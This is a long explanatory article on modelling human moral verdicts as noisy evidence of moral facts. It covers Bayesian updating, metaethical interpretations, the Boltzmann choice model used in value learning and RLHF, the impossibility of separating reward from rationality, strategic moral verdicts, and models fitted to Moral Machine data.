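# Human moral judgments as noisy observations of moral facts

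## What does it mean to treat a moral judgment as a noisy observation?

A noisy-observation model treats people's moral judgments as fallible evidence of moral facts that nobody can observe directly. A moral judgment here is a person's stated answer to a moral question, such as "this act is wrong", and a moral fact is whatever makes such an answer correct, if anything does. Someone using the model estimates how probable a given judgment would be if the act were wrong, and how probable it would be if the act were not. They then use these probabilities, called likelihoods, to infer from the judgment whether the act is wrong.

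The idea matters to moral philosophers, who test theories against intuitions about cases, and to designers of value learners, AI systems that infer what is valuable from human behaviour or statements. Designers have a standard likelihood for human choices, the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people pick better options more often. Moral verdicts are harder to model because there is no independent record of the correct answers to score the judges against.

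The simplest comparison is with measurement. Suppose a thermometer on a kitchen wall reads 24°C. The reading is a state of the thermometer, while the temperature is a state of the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes "indications", such as digits on a display or marks on a questionnaire, from "outcomes", which are claims about the thing measured. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires a model of the instrument and its surroundings. If the thermometer hangs above the stove, a reading of 24°C may support the conclusion that the room is at 21°C.

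Suppose a woman hears that a doctor lied to a patient to spare him distress, and she says the doctor acted wrongly. Her statement is a reading too, like a thermometer's, and an observer needs some model of how she came to make it before concluding anything about the lie. The analogy is weakest at calibration, because metrologists can trace a thermometer through a chain of comparisons to a primary standard, and ethics has no agreed equivalent.

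### A first judge and a second

An observer starts with a prior, the probability that she gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability that she gives it afterwards. The rule for moving between them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls conditionalization, sets the new probability of a hypothesis equal to its old probability conditional on the evidence. For a judge who calls an act wrong, Bayes' rule then gives:

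P(wrong | verdict) = P(verdict | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ [P(verdict | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(verdict | not wrong) × P(not wrong)]

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not the act is wrong, and an observer starts with a 50% prior that it is wrong. If the judge says the act is wrong, the observer's posterior is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 80%. The posterior equals the judge's reliability only because the prior was 50%. If the prior had been 10%, the same verdict would have raised it to only 31%.

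The effect of a second verdict is easier to calculate with odds. The first judge is four times as likely to say "wrong" of a wrong act as of a permissible one, so her verdict multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. If an independent second judge of the same reliability agrees, his verdict multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or 94%. If he merely repeats the first judge, he would have said "wrong" whether or not the act was wrong, so the multiplier is one and the probability stays at 80%. The table shows the chance that the second judge agrees once the first has said "wrong".

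| Second judge | Agrees if the act is wrong | Agrees if it is not | Multiplier | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, 80% reliable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Agrees 70% of the time, whatever the truth | 70% | 70% | 1 | 80% |

The last row shows that a second judge can be useless even if he doesn't always repeat the first judge's verdict. His usefulness depends only on whether he is more likely to agree when the first judge is right than when the first judge is wrong. So an observer cannot combine two verdicts by knowing only how strong each is on its own. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an online essay on evidence, makes the general point with two pieces of evidence, one that alone would make a hypothesis 90% likely and another that alone would make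 it 9% likely. Those two figures don't determine how likely the hypothesis is given both pieces of evidence.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that dependent opinions can sometimes count as extra evidence, and that the formal argument against this rests on an illegitimate assumption. His objection doesn't affect the lower rows of the table, which stipulate how the follower behaves, but real followers may behave differently. Someone who chose her teacher for his good judgment has used some judgment of her own, so her agreement with him may add some evidence.

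### Random error, bias and shared error

Suppose that many people score how bad the doctor's lie was, from 0 to 100, and that there is a true score m. One person's score can then be written as

score = m + b + c + e

where e is random error, which differs from one judgment to the next and averages out over many. The term b is bias, which pushes judgments in one direction and does not average out. The term c is shared error (also called correlated error), which has a common cause, so that one judge's mistake makes another's more likely. Perhaps all of them read the same misleading account of the doctor's motives.

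Suppose the true value m is 50, the bias b is 8, the shared error c is 5, and the random errors have a standard deviation of 20. The average of a hundred scores will be near 63, with a random error of about 2. Adding more judges would reduce the random error but wouldn't bring the average closer to 50. Averaging across cases can cancel the shared errors, because the next misleading account may push scores the other way, but it leaves a constant bias in place.

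A judge's bias does little harm if the observer knows how large it is. A strict judge might condemn 95% of wrong acts and also half of permissible ones. If the observer starts out thinking an act is 50% likely to be wrong, her verdict of "wrong" should raise that probability only to 66%, but her rarer verdict of "permissible" should lower it to 9%. An observer who mistakes her for the judge in the earlier example, who was equally reliable about wrong and permissible acts, will raise the probability too far, to 80%, when she says "wrong".

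### From fact to view to verdict

So far a single number has covered everything that happens between the fact and the words. It is better to separate two links. The moral fact, if there is one, bears on the judge's sincere view, and the sincere view bears on the stated verdict. If the fact affects the verdict only through the view, the likelihood is a sum over the views that she might hold:

P(verdict | fact) = Σ P(verdict | view) × P(view | fact)

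Ignorance, haste and partiality distort people's moral judgments, while tact, fear and strategy distort what they say about those judgments. *Value uncertainty*, an online essay that classifies the ways one can be unsure what people value, gives two examples of strategy. Eric is certain of his values but pretends to have doubts so that others will be more willing to change theirs. Fatma cares only about her own wellbeing but claims to be partly altruistic to get money from altruists.

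Verdicts alone cannot show whether a judge's errors come from her views or from how she reports them. A judge whose views are right 80% of the time and who always states them candidly is 80% reliable. A judge whose views are right 90% of the time but who states the opposite of her view one time in eight is equally reliable, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. Anonymity might improve the second judge's answers but would not improve the first's.

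### What the moral fact could be

In *Aligned AI May Depend on Moral Facts*, a post for AI alignment researchers, Worley (2018) counts any true moral proposition as a moral fact, whatever makes it true. The chain above is also neutral about what makes moral propositions true, but its first link differs greatly from one metaethical theory to another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of the claims are true. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. For realists, the hidden quantity is the moral fact itself, and "error" has its ordinary meaning, the gap between the reading and the real value. The thermometer fits this view best. But a likelihood also requires that people's views vary with the facts. Critics such as J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman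 argued that upbringing and culture would have given us the same beliefs whatever the moral facts were. If they are right, a moral verdict has a multiplier of one, like the echo in the table, and provides no evidence about the moral facts.

Realists face a smaller puzzle about how to interpret a judge's reliability. Many think basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If so, "what she would say if gratuitous cruelty were permissible" describes no possible situation. Calling her 80% reliable then has to mean either that she judges 80% of many different acts correctly or that the observer has 80% confidence in her judgment.

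Constructivists, and others who tie moral truth to idealised human responses, say that an act is wrong if a suitable judge, such as a fully rational agent or an impartial spectator, would condemn it. The hidden quantity is then the idealised response, and error is the distance between it and the person's actual response. This makes the first link more believable, at least where the ideal judge is an improved version of the person herself, because what she thinks today is plausibly some guide to what she would think after learning more. The difficulty is in choosing which improvements define the ideal judge, and the account depends heavily on that choice.

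For a relativist, what is true for one person or society may be false for another. The hidden quantity is each person's or society's own standard, and error means misjudging that standard. An observation model still works within a group that shares a standard, but it doesn't justify pooling judgments across groups with different standards. If the second judge in the earlier example answers to a different standard from the first, his judgment is an observation of a different quantity, and the step from 80% to 94% is no longer justified. On the crudest subjectivism, where "stealing is wrong" means only "I disapprove of stealing", a speaker can still lie or misread her own attitude, but she can hardly be mistaken in any other way.

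Error theorists deny that there are any moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes them as thinking that moral judgments aim at truth but systematically miss it, much as atheists regard theistic claims. An error theorist therefore gives the hypothesis that the act is wrong a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule the probability stays at zero however many people judge the act. She can use the same mathematics only to estimate something else, such as what people believe or approve of.

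Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgment expresses something like a desire or a feeling of disapproval instead of a belief. On the simple version of this view, the first link disappears. The second remains, but the hidden quantity is the speaker's attitude. Some non-cognitivists, called quasi-realists, also speak of moral truth, on the ground that calling a claim true merely reasserts it. This does not restore the first link by itself, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* notes that quasi-realists deny that moral facts explain anything. They would need another reason why views and facts should vary together.

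James Lenman, who is sympathetic to non-cognitivism, has offered a more promising target. On his account, someone who wonders whether lying is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply that this is doubt about an empirical matter. She could be sure what her improved self would say and still doubt whether it was right. That seems a good objection to Lenman's account of moral doubt, but it is less of a problem for an observation model. The model can still be used to estimate the improved self's attitudes, as long as the result is treated only as a finding about psychology.

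A value learner must also distinguish how likely it is that breaking a promise is wrong from how seriously wrong it would be. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a desire has only one strength, so it cannot represent both. Michael Ridge tried to explain moral certainty partly by the strength of one desire relative to a person's others. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love, which strengthens some of those other desires, would then make a person less certain of her morals. *Attitudinal ambivalence* instead identifies moral doubt with holding conflicting attitudes to the same thing. If that is right, a person who condemns an act on Monday and excuses it on Thursday may be expressing a mixed attitude on both days. A learner that treated the difference as random error and averaged the two answers would then discard part of what it was meant to measure.

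### What people value and what is right

These readings leave two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. The first is about what people value. An observer watching a smoker cannot tell whether he values cigarettes more than extra years of life or does not know that they shorten life. The second remains even after the first is settled, because a value learner must still decide whether to serve what he wants now or what he would want with accurate beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) leaves that question open.

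A person can know all the relevant empirical facts and still be uncertain about what is right. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She has no empirical uncertainty about the choice, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give the money away. For a realist, moral uncertainty is separate from empirical uncertainty, and complete knowledge of what a slave-owning society approved of would not settle whether slavery was permissible there. For someone who equates moral truth with idealised values, resolving enough empirical uncertainty would also resolve the moral uncertainty.

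The same verdict therefore needs one likelihood for inferring what the speaker thinks and another for inferring what is morally true. Suppose people's statements match their own views 95% of the time, while those views match the moral facts only 60% of the time. From an even prior, one statement that an act is wrong makes it 95% probable that the speaker thinks so and 59% probable that the act is wrong. A designer who measured the first figure and used it in place of the second would be badly overconfident that the act is wrong.

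Existing statistical work on moral labels can avoid the second figure. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) applies Bayesian methods to more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 texts, and models disagreement among annotators instead of assuming one fixed correct label. The annotators identified the moral values in the texts, so even an error theorist could accept the results.

A learner that tries to learn only people's values cannot avoid metaethics entirely, because those values conflict. Worley first argued that an AI system could not be aligned with humanity unless moral facts existed, since nothing else would determine how to settle such conflicts. After readers objected, he weakened this to the claim that alignment requires only normative assumptions. Someone still has to choose those assumptions, because Bayes' rule does not supply them.

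## Why do value learners assume that people tend to choose what they value more?

Value learners usually rely on the Boltzmann likelihood, the rule that people pick better options more often. Without some rule of this kind, a learner could not infer anything from a choice, because it could not calculate how probable the choice would have been if the person had valued something else.

### Inferring a hidden reward

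In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner uses people's behaviour to infer the hidden reward function, which scores outcomes or acts and would explain that behaviour. Suppose a woman takes a long route around a rug to reach her front door. The learner compares her path with the shorter ones across the rug and infers that she probably wants to keep the rug clean.

A learner can also show people two options and ask which they prefer. Chatbot developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward function to the annotators' choices and train the chatbot to score highly on it. One comparison usually reveals less than one demonstration, because the person rejects only one alternative instead of all the others. For example, if someone compares two paths that both end at the front door, her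 preference between them is no evidence that she wants to reach the door.

In both cases the learner applies Bayes' rule as before, except that the hypotheses are now reward functions. For a person choosing option c from a set C, the Boltzmann likelihood is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and the rationality parameter β sets how consistently she picks the better option. With two options it reduces to

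P(A over B) = logistic(β × [r(A) − r(B)]), where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The two-option form, usually with β set to 1, is also called the Bradley–Terry model.

| β | Chance of picking the better of two options whose rewards differ by 1 | Chances of picking options worth 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 73% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 95%, 5%, 0.2% |

Suppose a learner initially assigns equal probability to a woman valuing tea one unit more than coffee and to her valuing coffee one unit more than tea. With β = 1, the learner multiplies the odds of the tea hypothesis by e, about 2.7, each time she picks tea, and divides them by e each time she picks coffee. After two teas and a coffee, the tea hypothesis has a probability of 73%, the same as after a single tea. Much of the model's practical appeal is that it tolerates mistakes. If the learner assumed that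 people always pick the best option, a single mistake would permanently rule out the true reward.

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Choices alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

### Where the rule came from

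R. Duncan Luce proposed the underlying choice rule in 1959. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) explains that his axiom amounts to requiring that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If every option also has some chance of being chosen, each must have a fixed positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as exp(β × r) gives the Boltzmann likelihood.

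The axiom can fail when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter takes the train and a red bus equally often, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the two buses have equal weights, Luce's rule predicts that she will take the train a third of the time. If she doesn't care about the colour of buses, she will presumably still take the train half the time.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the Boltzmann model to many kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options that may be unstated. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that she probably wanted it to stop. The designer has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to worse inferences. They combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying the likelihoods,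 which is valid only if the errors are independent conditional on the reward.

### Random utility

One justification for the formula places the randomness in how options strike the person at the moment of choice. Each option has a perceived value, equal to its true value plus noise, and she picks whichever seems best. She therefore picks A over B whenever

noise(B) − noise(A) < r(A) − r(B)

The probability that she picks A depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, their difference follows a logistic distribution. The two-option formula then gives exactly the probability that she picks A, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the noise. Gumbel noise also yields the formula for many options.

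Modellers favour Gumbel noise mostly for convenience. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) explains that it approximates normal noise and is easier to work with. Normal noise gives a different model, called Thurstone–Mosteller. For two options the difference hardly matters, because a normal curve of suitable width stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that normal noise violates Luce's axiom for larger sets of options.

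A riskier assumption is that the noise favours neither option. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming, among other things, that the perceived difference is centred on the true difference. In the earlier equation for scores, this allows random error but not bias or shared error. If attractive packaging makes a product seem two units better to everyone, the learner will count those two units as part of the product's reward.

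*Gibbs Sampling with People* allows the noise to include differences between people's utilities, so the noise does not have to be error. For example, if 27% of a group pick coffee because they like it more, they haven't made a mistake.

### Maximum entropy

A second justification is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Under this principle, the observer should use the most spread-out distribution that fits what she knows, because any other would assume information she lacks.

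Jeon and colleagues apply the principle to a person who settles for options that are good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that this person's choices earn, on average, ε less than the best option would. The observer then maximises

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) r(c) = max r − ε and Σ p(c) = 1

Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives log p(c) = β × r(c) + constant, where β is the multiplier that enforces the condition on average reward. Taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann likelihood. A smaller average loss gives a larger β. For two options whose rewards differ by one unit, an average loss of 0.27 gives β = 1 and a loss of 0.05 gives β = 3. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions another version, in which the constraints come from observed behaviour. An observer might require the model to match how often people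 step on the rug.

This argument works only if the observer knows nothing about people's mistakes beyond the averages. If the observer also knows that people overvalue whatever they saw first, that adds a constraint, and the result is no longer the simple Boltzmann model. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that β is positive. If a person's choices have less value on average than random picks would, the same steps give a negative β. That people tend to choose what they value more is therefore an assumption, which enters the argument through the size of ε.

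### Costly thinking

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain the randomness by the effort of deliberating. A person starts with habits, which give each option a probability p₀, and thinking moves her to new probabilities p. They assume that the cost of bringing an event about depends only on its probability, that less probable events cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, so narrowing eight equally likely options to one costs three times as much as narrowing two to one. A person who strikes the best balance between value and effort maximises

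Σ p(c) r(c) − (1/β) × Σ p(c) log [p(c) ÷ p₀(c)]

and the solution is p(c) proportional to p₀(c) × exp(β × r(c)). A high β now means that thinking is cheap.

This matches the Boltzmann likelihood only if the person's habits favour no option. Suppose habit alone would make a diner order fish nine times in ten, but she values the curry one unit more. With β = 1 she orders the curry 23% of the time, and with β = 3 she orders it 69% of the time. A learner that assumed β = 1 and ignored the habit would conclude from the 23% rate that she values the fish 1.2 units more than the curry.

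A fixed β also requires thinking to be equally hard in every choice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this requirement and lets β vary between comparisons. An even split of votes could then mean that the options are close in value, or that they differ greatly in a way that is hard to notice, as when one of two fluent answers is subtly misleading.

### Why behaviour cannot separate reward from rationality

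It would be reassuring if a learner could check from behaviour alone that people lean towards what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that it cannot. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. Their theorem says that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. These pairs, among others, fit the same person equally well:

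- a fully rational planner with reward R
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst option, with reward −R
- a planner that ignores rewards and produces her behaviour anyway, with a reward of zero everywhere

A woman who always takes tea may love tea and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because β × R equals (−β) × (−R). More observation would not help, since the theorem holds even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Asking her would not help either, because saying "I like tea" is also behaviour, and an anti-rational woman who hates tea might say it too.

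A learner cannot reject the anti-rational explanation just by preferring simpler explanations, even if it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Turning the rational pair into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so the two descriptions are almost equally long in any programming language where a minus sign takes little code.

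Simplicity may even favour absurd explanations over the true one. Suppose the reward is 1 for whatever the woman actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward. Describing this pair takes little more than describing her behaviour. In the published version of the paper, *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a realistic pair must contain more information, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a realistic pair.

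People's preferences may still be knowable despite the theorem. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. In the earlier version's example, a contestant at a spelling bee says a wrong letter, curses and blushes. A learner can treat her embarrassment as a sign that she failed to get what she wanted only if someone has given it that assumption.

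The assumption that β is positive is a normative assumption of this kind. It is hard to doubt for choices between tea and coffee, but it needs a separate argument for moral judgments.

### How people depart from the model

Even with the sign of β settled, people make systematic errors, whereas the model assumes random ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several well-known biases. People react to how a choice is framed, give losses more weight than equal gains, anchor on irrelevant numbers, and misjudge high and low probabilities.

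The model also rules out cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence that no single score per chatbot fits the votes, but the misfit is small, and the evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half-wins. The votes also pool many people and prompts, so the cycles need not come from any one person's inconsistency.

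People also differ greatly in β. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, they knew the right answers, so each person's β could be measured directly. The values ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For the smallest gap, a person with no bias towards either bar would be right about 61% of the time at the lowest β and about 94% at the highest.

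Researchers still use the model widely, often with changes to β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. They lower β for comparisons that a language model rates as very likely to reflect a cognitive bias. They report that the resulting chatbots favour biased answers less often, even when biased labels outnumber sound ones by three to one. But they simulated those labels, and a β near zero makes the learner mostly ignore a misleading comparison, not learn the opposite from it.

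*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the model to a person who is still finding out what she likes. A constant β can represent her failure to pick the best option but not her learning, so the paper also assumes that her estimate of the reward approaches the true reward over time.

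## Does the same model fit moral verdicts?

Researchers already fit the Boltzmann model to moral verdicts, and it predicts them fairly well. But the arguments that justify it for choices are much weaker for verdicts. A good fit shows how people's statements relate to their own views, but not how those views relate to moral truth.

For someone who compares two acts, the verdict version of the likelihood is

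P(says A is worse than B) = logistic(β × [b(A) − b(B)])

where b(A) and b(B) are the moral badness of the two acts. If lying to a patient is one unit worse than cancelling his appointment, and β is 1, she will call the lie worse 73% of the time.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) applies the same formula to annotators' choices between two responses to a moral dilemma. It scores each response by a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text, with the weights chosen to best predict the annotators' answers. A designer can treat these scores as estimates of true badness only with a further assumption, which the justifications for the choice model would have to supply.

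### Do the justifications carry over?

Someone who wants tea but picks coffee has to drink the coffee. Someone who says that stealing is worse than lying, when the opposite is true, usually loses nothing by her mistake. This matters most for the argument from costly thinking, in which people depart from their habits only as far as the better option repays the effort. Suppose habit alone would lead a judge to the true verdict with probability p₀, and giving the true verdict is worth v to her. Ortega and Braun's formula then makes the odds of a true verdict

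p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀) × exp(β × v)

If v is zero, the last factor is one, and she gives her habitual answer however easy thinking is.

Many people want to be right about moral questions, so v may well be positive. But the verdict likelihood also requires the odds of a true verdict to rise with the gap in badness between the two acts. A judge who just likes being right gains as much from a true verdict on a close case as on an obvious one. The formula follows only if how much she minds a mistake is proportional to that gap, and if her habits favour neither answer.

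The random-utility argument requires the judge's perception of each act to equal the act's true badness plus noise that favours neither act, but it doesn't require her to gain anything. Suppose everyone perceives killing as two units worse than letting die. A learner will fit a two-unit difference whether that perception is accurate or biased, and moral philosophers disagree about which it is. A shopper misled by attractive packaging can discover her mistake by using the product, but there is no similar way to check a perception of badness.

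The maximum-entropy argument requires a figure for how far people's answers fall short of the best ones on average. Xing could measure how accurately people compare angles, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check verdicts against. For pairs of acts that differ by one unit, an accuracy of 60% would give a β of 0.4, and 40% would give −0.4. So the argument can supply the shape of the curve for verdicts, but not how steep it is or whether it rises or falls.

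### Verdicts that do not fit one scale

Many moral questions ask whether an act is permissible, not which of two acts is worse. The model then needs a threshold t, the badness above which an act counts as wrong:

P(says A is wrong) = logistic(β × [b(A) − t])

With β = 1 and an act of badness 3, a judge whose threshold is 2 calls the act wrong 73% of the time, and a judge whose threshold is 4 does so 27% of the time. They agree about how bad the act is and differ only about how bad an act must be to count as wrong. We cannot infer this from yes-or-no verdicts, because adding one unit to t and to every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Nor can we infer the threshold from comparisons between acts, since the worse of two acts may still be permissible.

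Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. Some people hold that torture is worse than any number of lies. But if a lie has a badness of 1, torture has a badness of 1,000, and badness adds up, the model implies that 1,001 lies are worse than one act of torture. A modeller could make torture infinitely bad, but the model would then predict that the judge always calls torture worse than lying, and a single contrary judgment would rule out the hypothesis. The formula also couldn't compare one act of torture with two, since both would be infinitely bad.

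Some pairs of acts may have no common measure. Suppose a judge has to say whether it is worse to betray a friend or to abandon a patient, and her answers split evenly. According to the model, the acts are equally bad. If the betrayal also includes an insult that makes it half a unit worse, then with β = 3 she should call it worse than the abandonment 82% of the time. But the insult may leave her as torn as before, even though she never doubts that a betrayal with an insult is worse than the same betrayal without one. No set of scores fits all three answers. Philosophers use cases like this in small-improvement arguments, which are meant to show that some options are incomparable.

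A researcher can also look for a consistent ranking without assuming the logistic curve. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a fixed ranking of seven moral principles fits a judge's verdicts. A ranking fits if, for every pair of principles, the judge says at least half the time that violating the higher-ranked one is worse. A stricter version of the test requires at least 90% of the time. The judges in that paper are language models, but the test would work for people too.

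The logistic model also constrains how the percentages combine. If a judge calls A worse than B 60% of the time, and B worse than C 60% of the time, the model predicts that she will call A worse than C 69% of the time. If she did so 95% of the time, she would still have a consistent ranking, but no set of scores in the model would reproduce all three percentages.

### Verdicts that make a good impression

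People may benefit from how their moral verdicts sound to others, even when they gain nothing from the verdicts being true. Most experiments on this use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, Jin and Peng (2021) had 210 Chinese college students rate a fictional student who had answered three such dilemmas. On a seven-point scale, they rated the student as warmer for rejecting the harm than for accepting it (4.9 against 3.8), but as less competent (4.1 against 4.7).

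Earlier studies had found that people also put more trust in those who reject the harm. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, object that those studies used a narrow set of dilemmas and that people don't always trust those who reject the harm more. When people do think better of them, they may overestimate them. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, found that people expect those who reject the harm to behave more prosocially in economic games than they actually do.

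People seem to anticipate these impressions and adjust their verdicts to suit. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) found across seven studies that people shifted their public verdicts, but not their private ones, towards whichever trait the situation favoured. In one of these experiments, described in Rom's *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, two hundred Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship that they badly wanted. Half read that the foundation wanted good-natured, helpful scholars, and half that it wanted skilled, ambitious ones. They then rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to cause harm for a better overall outcome, both as they would answer the interviewers and as they would privately.

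The public ratings averaged 4.4 in the first group and 5.4 in the second. The private ratings did not shift, so strategy is the better explanation, at least for an interview that people only imagined. If the two descriptions had changed people's real views, by prompting them to think more about feelings or more about logic, the private ratings should have shifted too.

Jin and Peng found a similar shift when money seemed to be at stake. They told 71 students that their pay would depend on how well they did in a mock job interview. Students who applied to be restaurant managers accepted the harm more readily (3.8 out of 7) than those who applied to be receptionists at a mental health centre (3.0). But Jin and Peng did not compare these answers with private ones, so the role may have changed what some students thought as well as what they said.

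Other people's answers affect verdicts too. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) had 103 participants in Poland judge privately whether the people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same stories aloud, after three accomplices of the experimenters had each given the opposite of the participant's private answer. On average, they changed 43% of their answers. That figure probably overstates the effect of the pressure, because it counts every change, including any they would have made without it, and the stories described only moderately wrong behaviour.

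Bocian and colleagues distinguish two reasons people conform, wanting the group's approval and taking the group's answer as information. Only the second would change a person's view. Approval seems to matter from an early age. *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior* (Lee and Song, 2024) found that three-year-olds conformed more when silent observers were watching, though each experiment had only 30 children.

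The Boltzmann model can still describe strategic verdicts, as choices about what to say. The reward is then partly the social benefit of saying it. For a judge who perceives badness accurately, write s for the social advantage of saying that A is worse:

P(says A is worse than B) = logistic(β × [b(A) − b(B)] + s)

Her verdicts split evenly if A is one unit worse, β is 1, and the audience's disapproval makes s equal to −1. A learner that leaves out s will then conclude that the acts are equally bad. Pooling verdicts from other judges who face the same audience would not help, because those judges would lean the same way. Comparing public verdicts with private ones would help the learner find out only what the judges think.

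### Models of Moral Machine verdicts

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks them which of two groups it should kill. The characters vary in age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Visitors have made about 40 million decisions.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted the verdict likelihood to some of them. They described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many old people or doctors it would save, and gave each visitor a weight for every feature. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. To get the probability that the visitor tells the car to swerve, they subtracted the score for staying on course from the score for swerving and applied the logistic function to the difference.

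A typical visitor judges only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate 18 weights well. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each person's weights are random draws from a bell curve centred on the average weights of her group, such as her country. Evidence about one person then improves the estimates for the others. The model also estimates how the weights are correlated, so if people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, evidence about the first weight shifts the estimate of the second. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to the first eight verdicts of up to 128 people and used it to predict their next five. It predicted these better than three simpler models, including one that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person in isolation.

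They also checked the model against how long people took to answer. Using 22,451 verdicts from 1,727 Americans, they estimated each person's probability of choosing to swerve in each dilemma, and used its distance from 50% to measure certainty. People answered more slowly, on average, when the distance was small. Because the model had not used the response times, this suggests that the gap between the scores reflects something real in people's minds, such as how torn they feel. It isn't evidence that the scores are morally correct, since someone with a firm but mistaken conviction would also answer quickly.

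In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) modeled 15.2 million verdicts on dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simplest model adds up a fixed value for each character on a side and puts the two totals into the Boltzmann formula. It predicted 71.9% of the verdicts in data it had not been fitted to. They then added penalties for sides that the car could save only by swerving and for sides crossing illegally. A neural network that could combine the characters in any way still did better than this expanded model, so the expanded model was missing some regular patterns.

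To find those patterns, Agrawal and colleagues compared the model with the network instead of the raw data, because the largest discrepancies with the raw data are often noise. For example, in one dilemma, 99% of 649 people let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% made the equivalent choice. The comparison with the network revealed a more systematic failure. When a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane, the model's two penalties together outweighed the human's higher value. In one such case, the model predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, but only 30% did.

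| Model | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Plus penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
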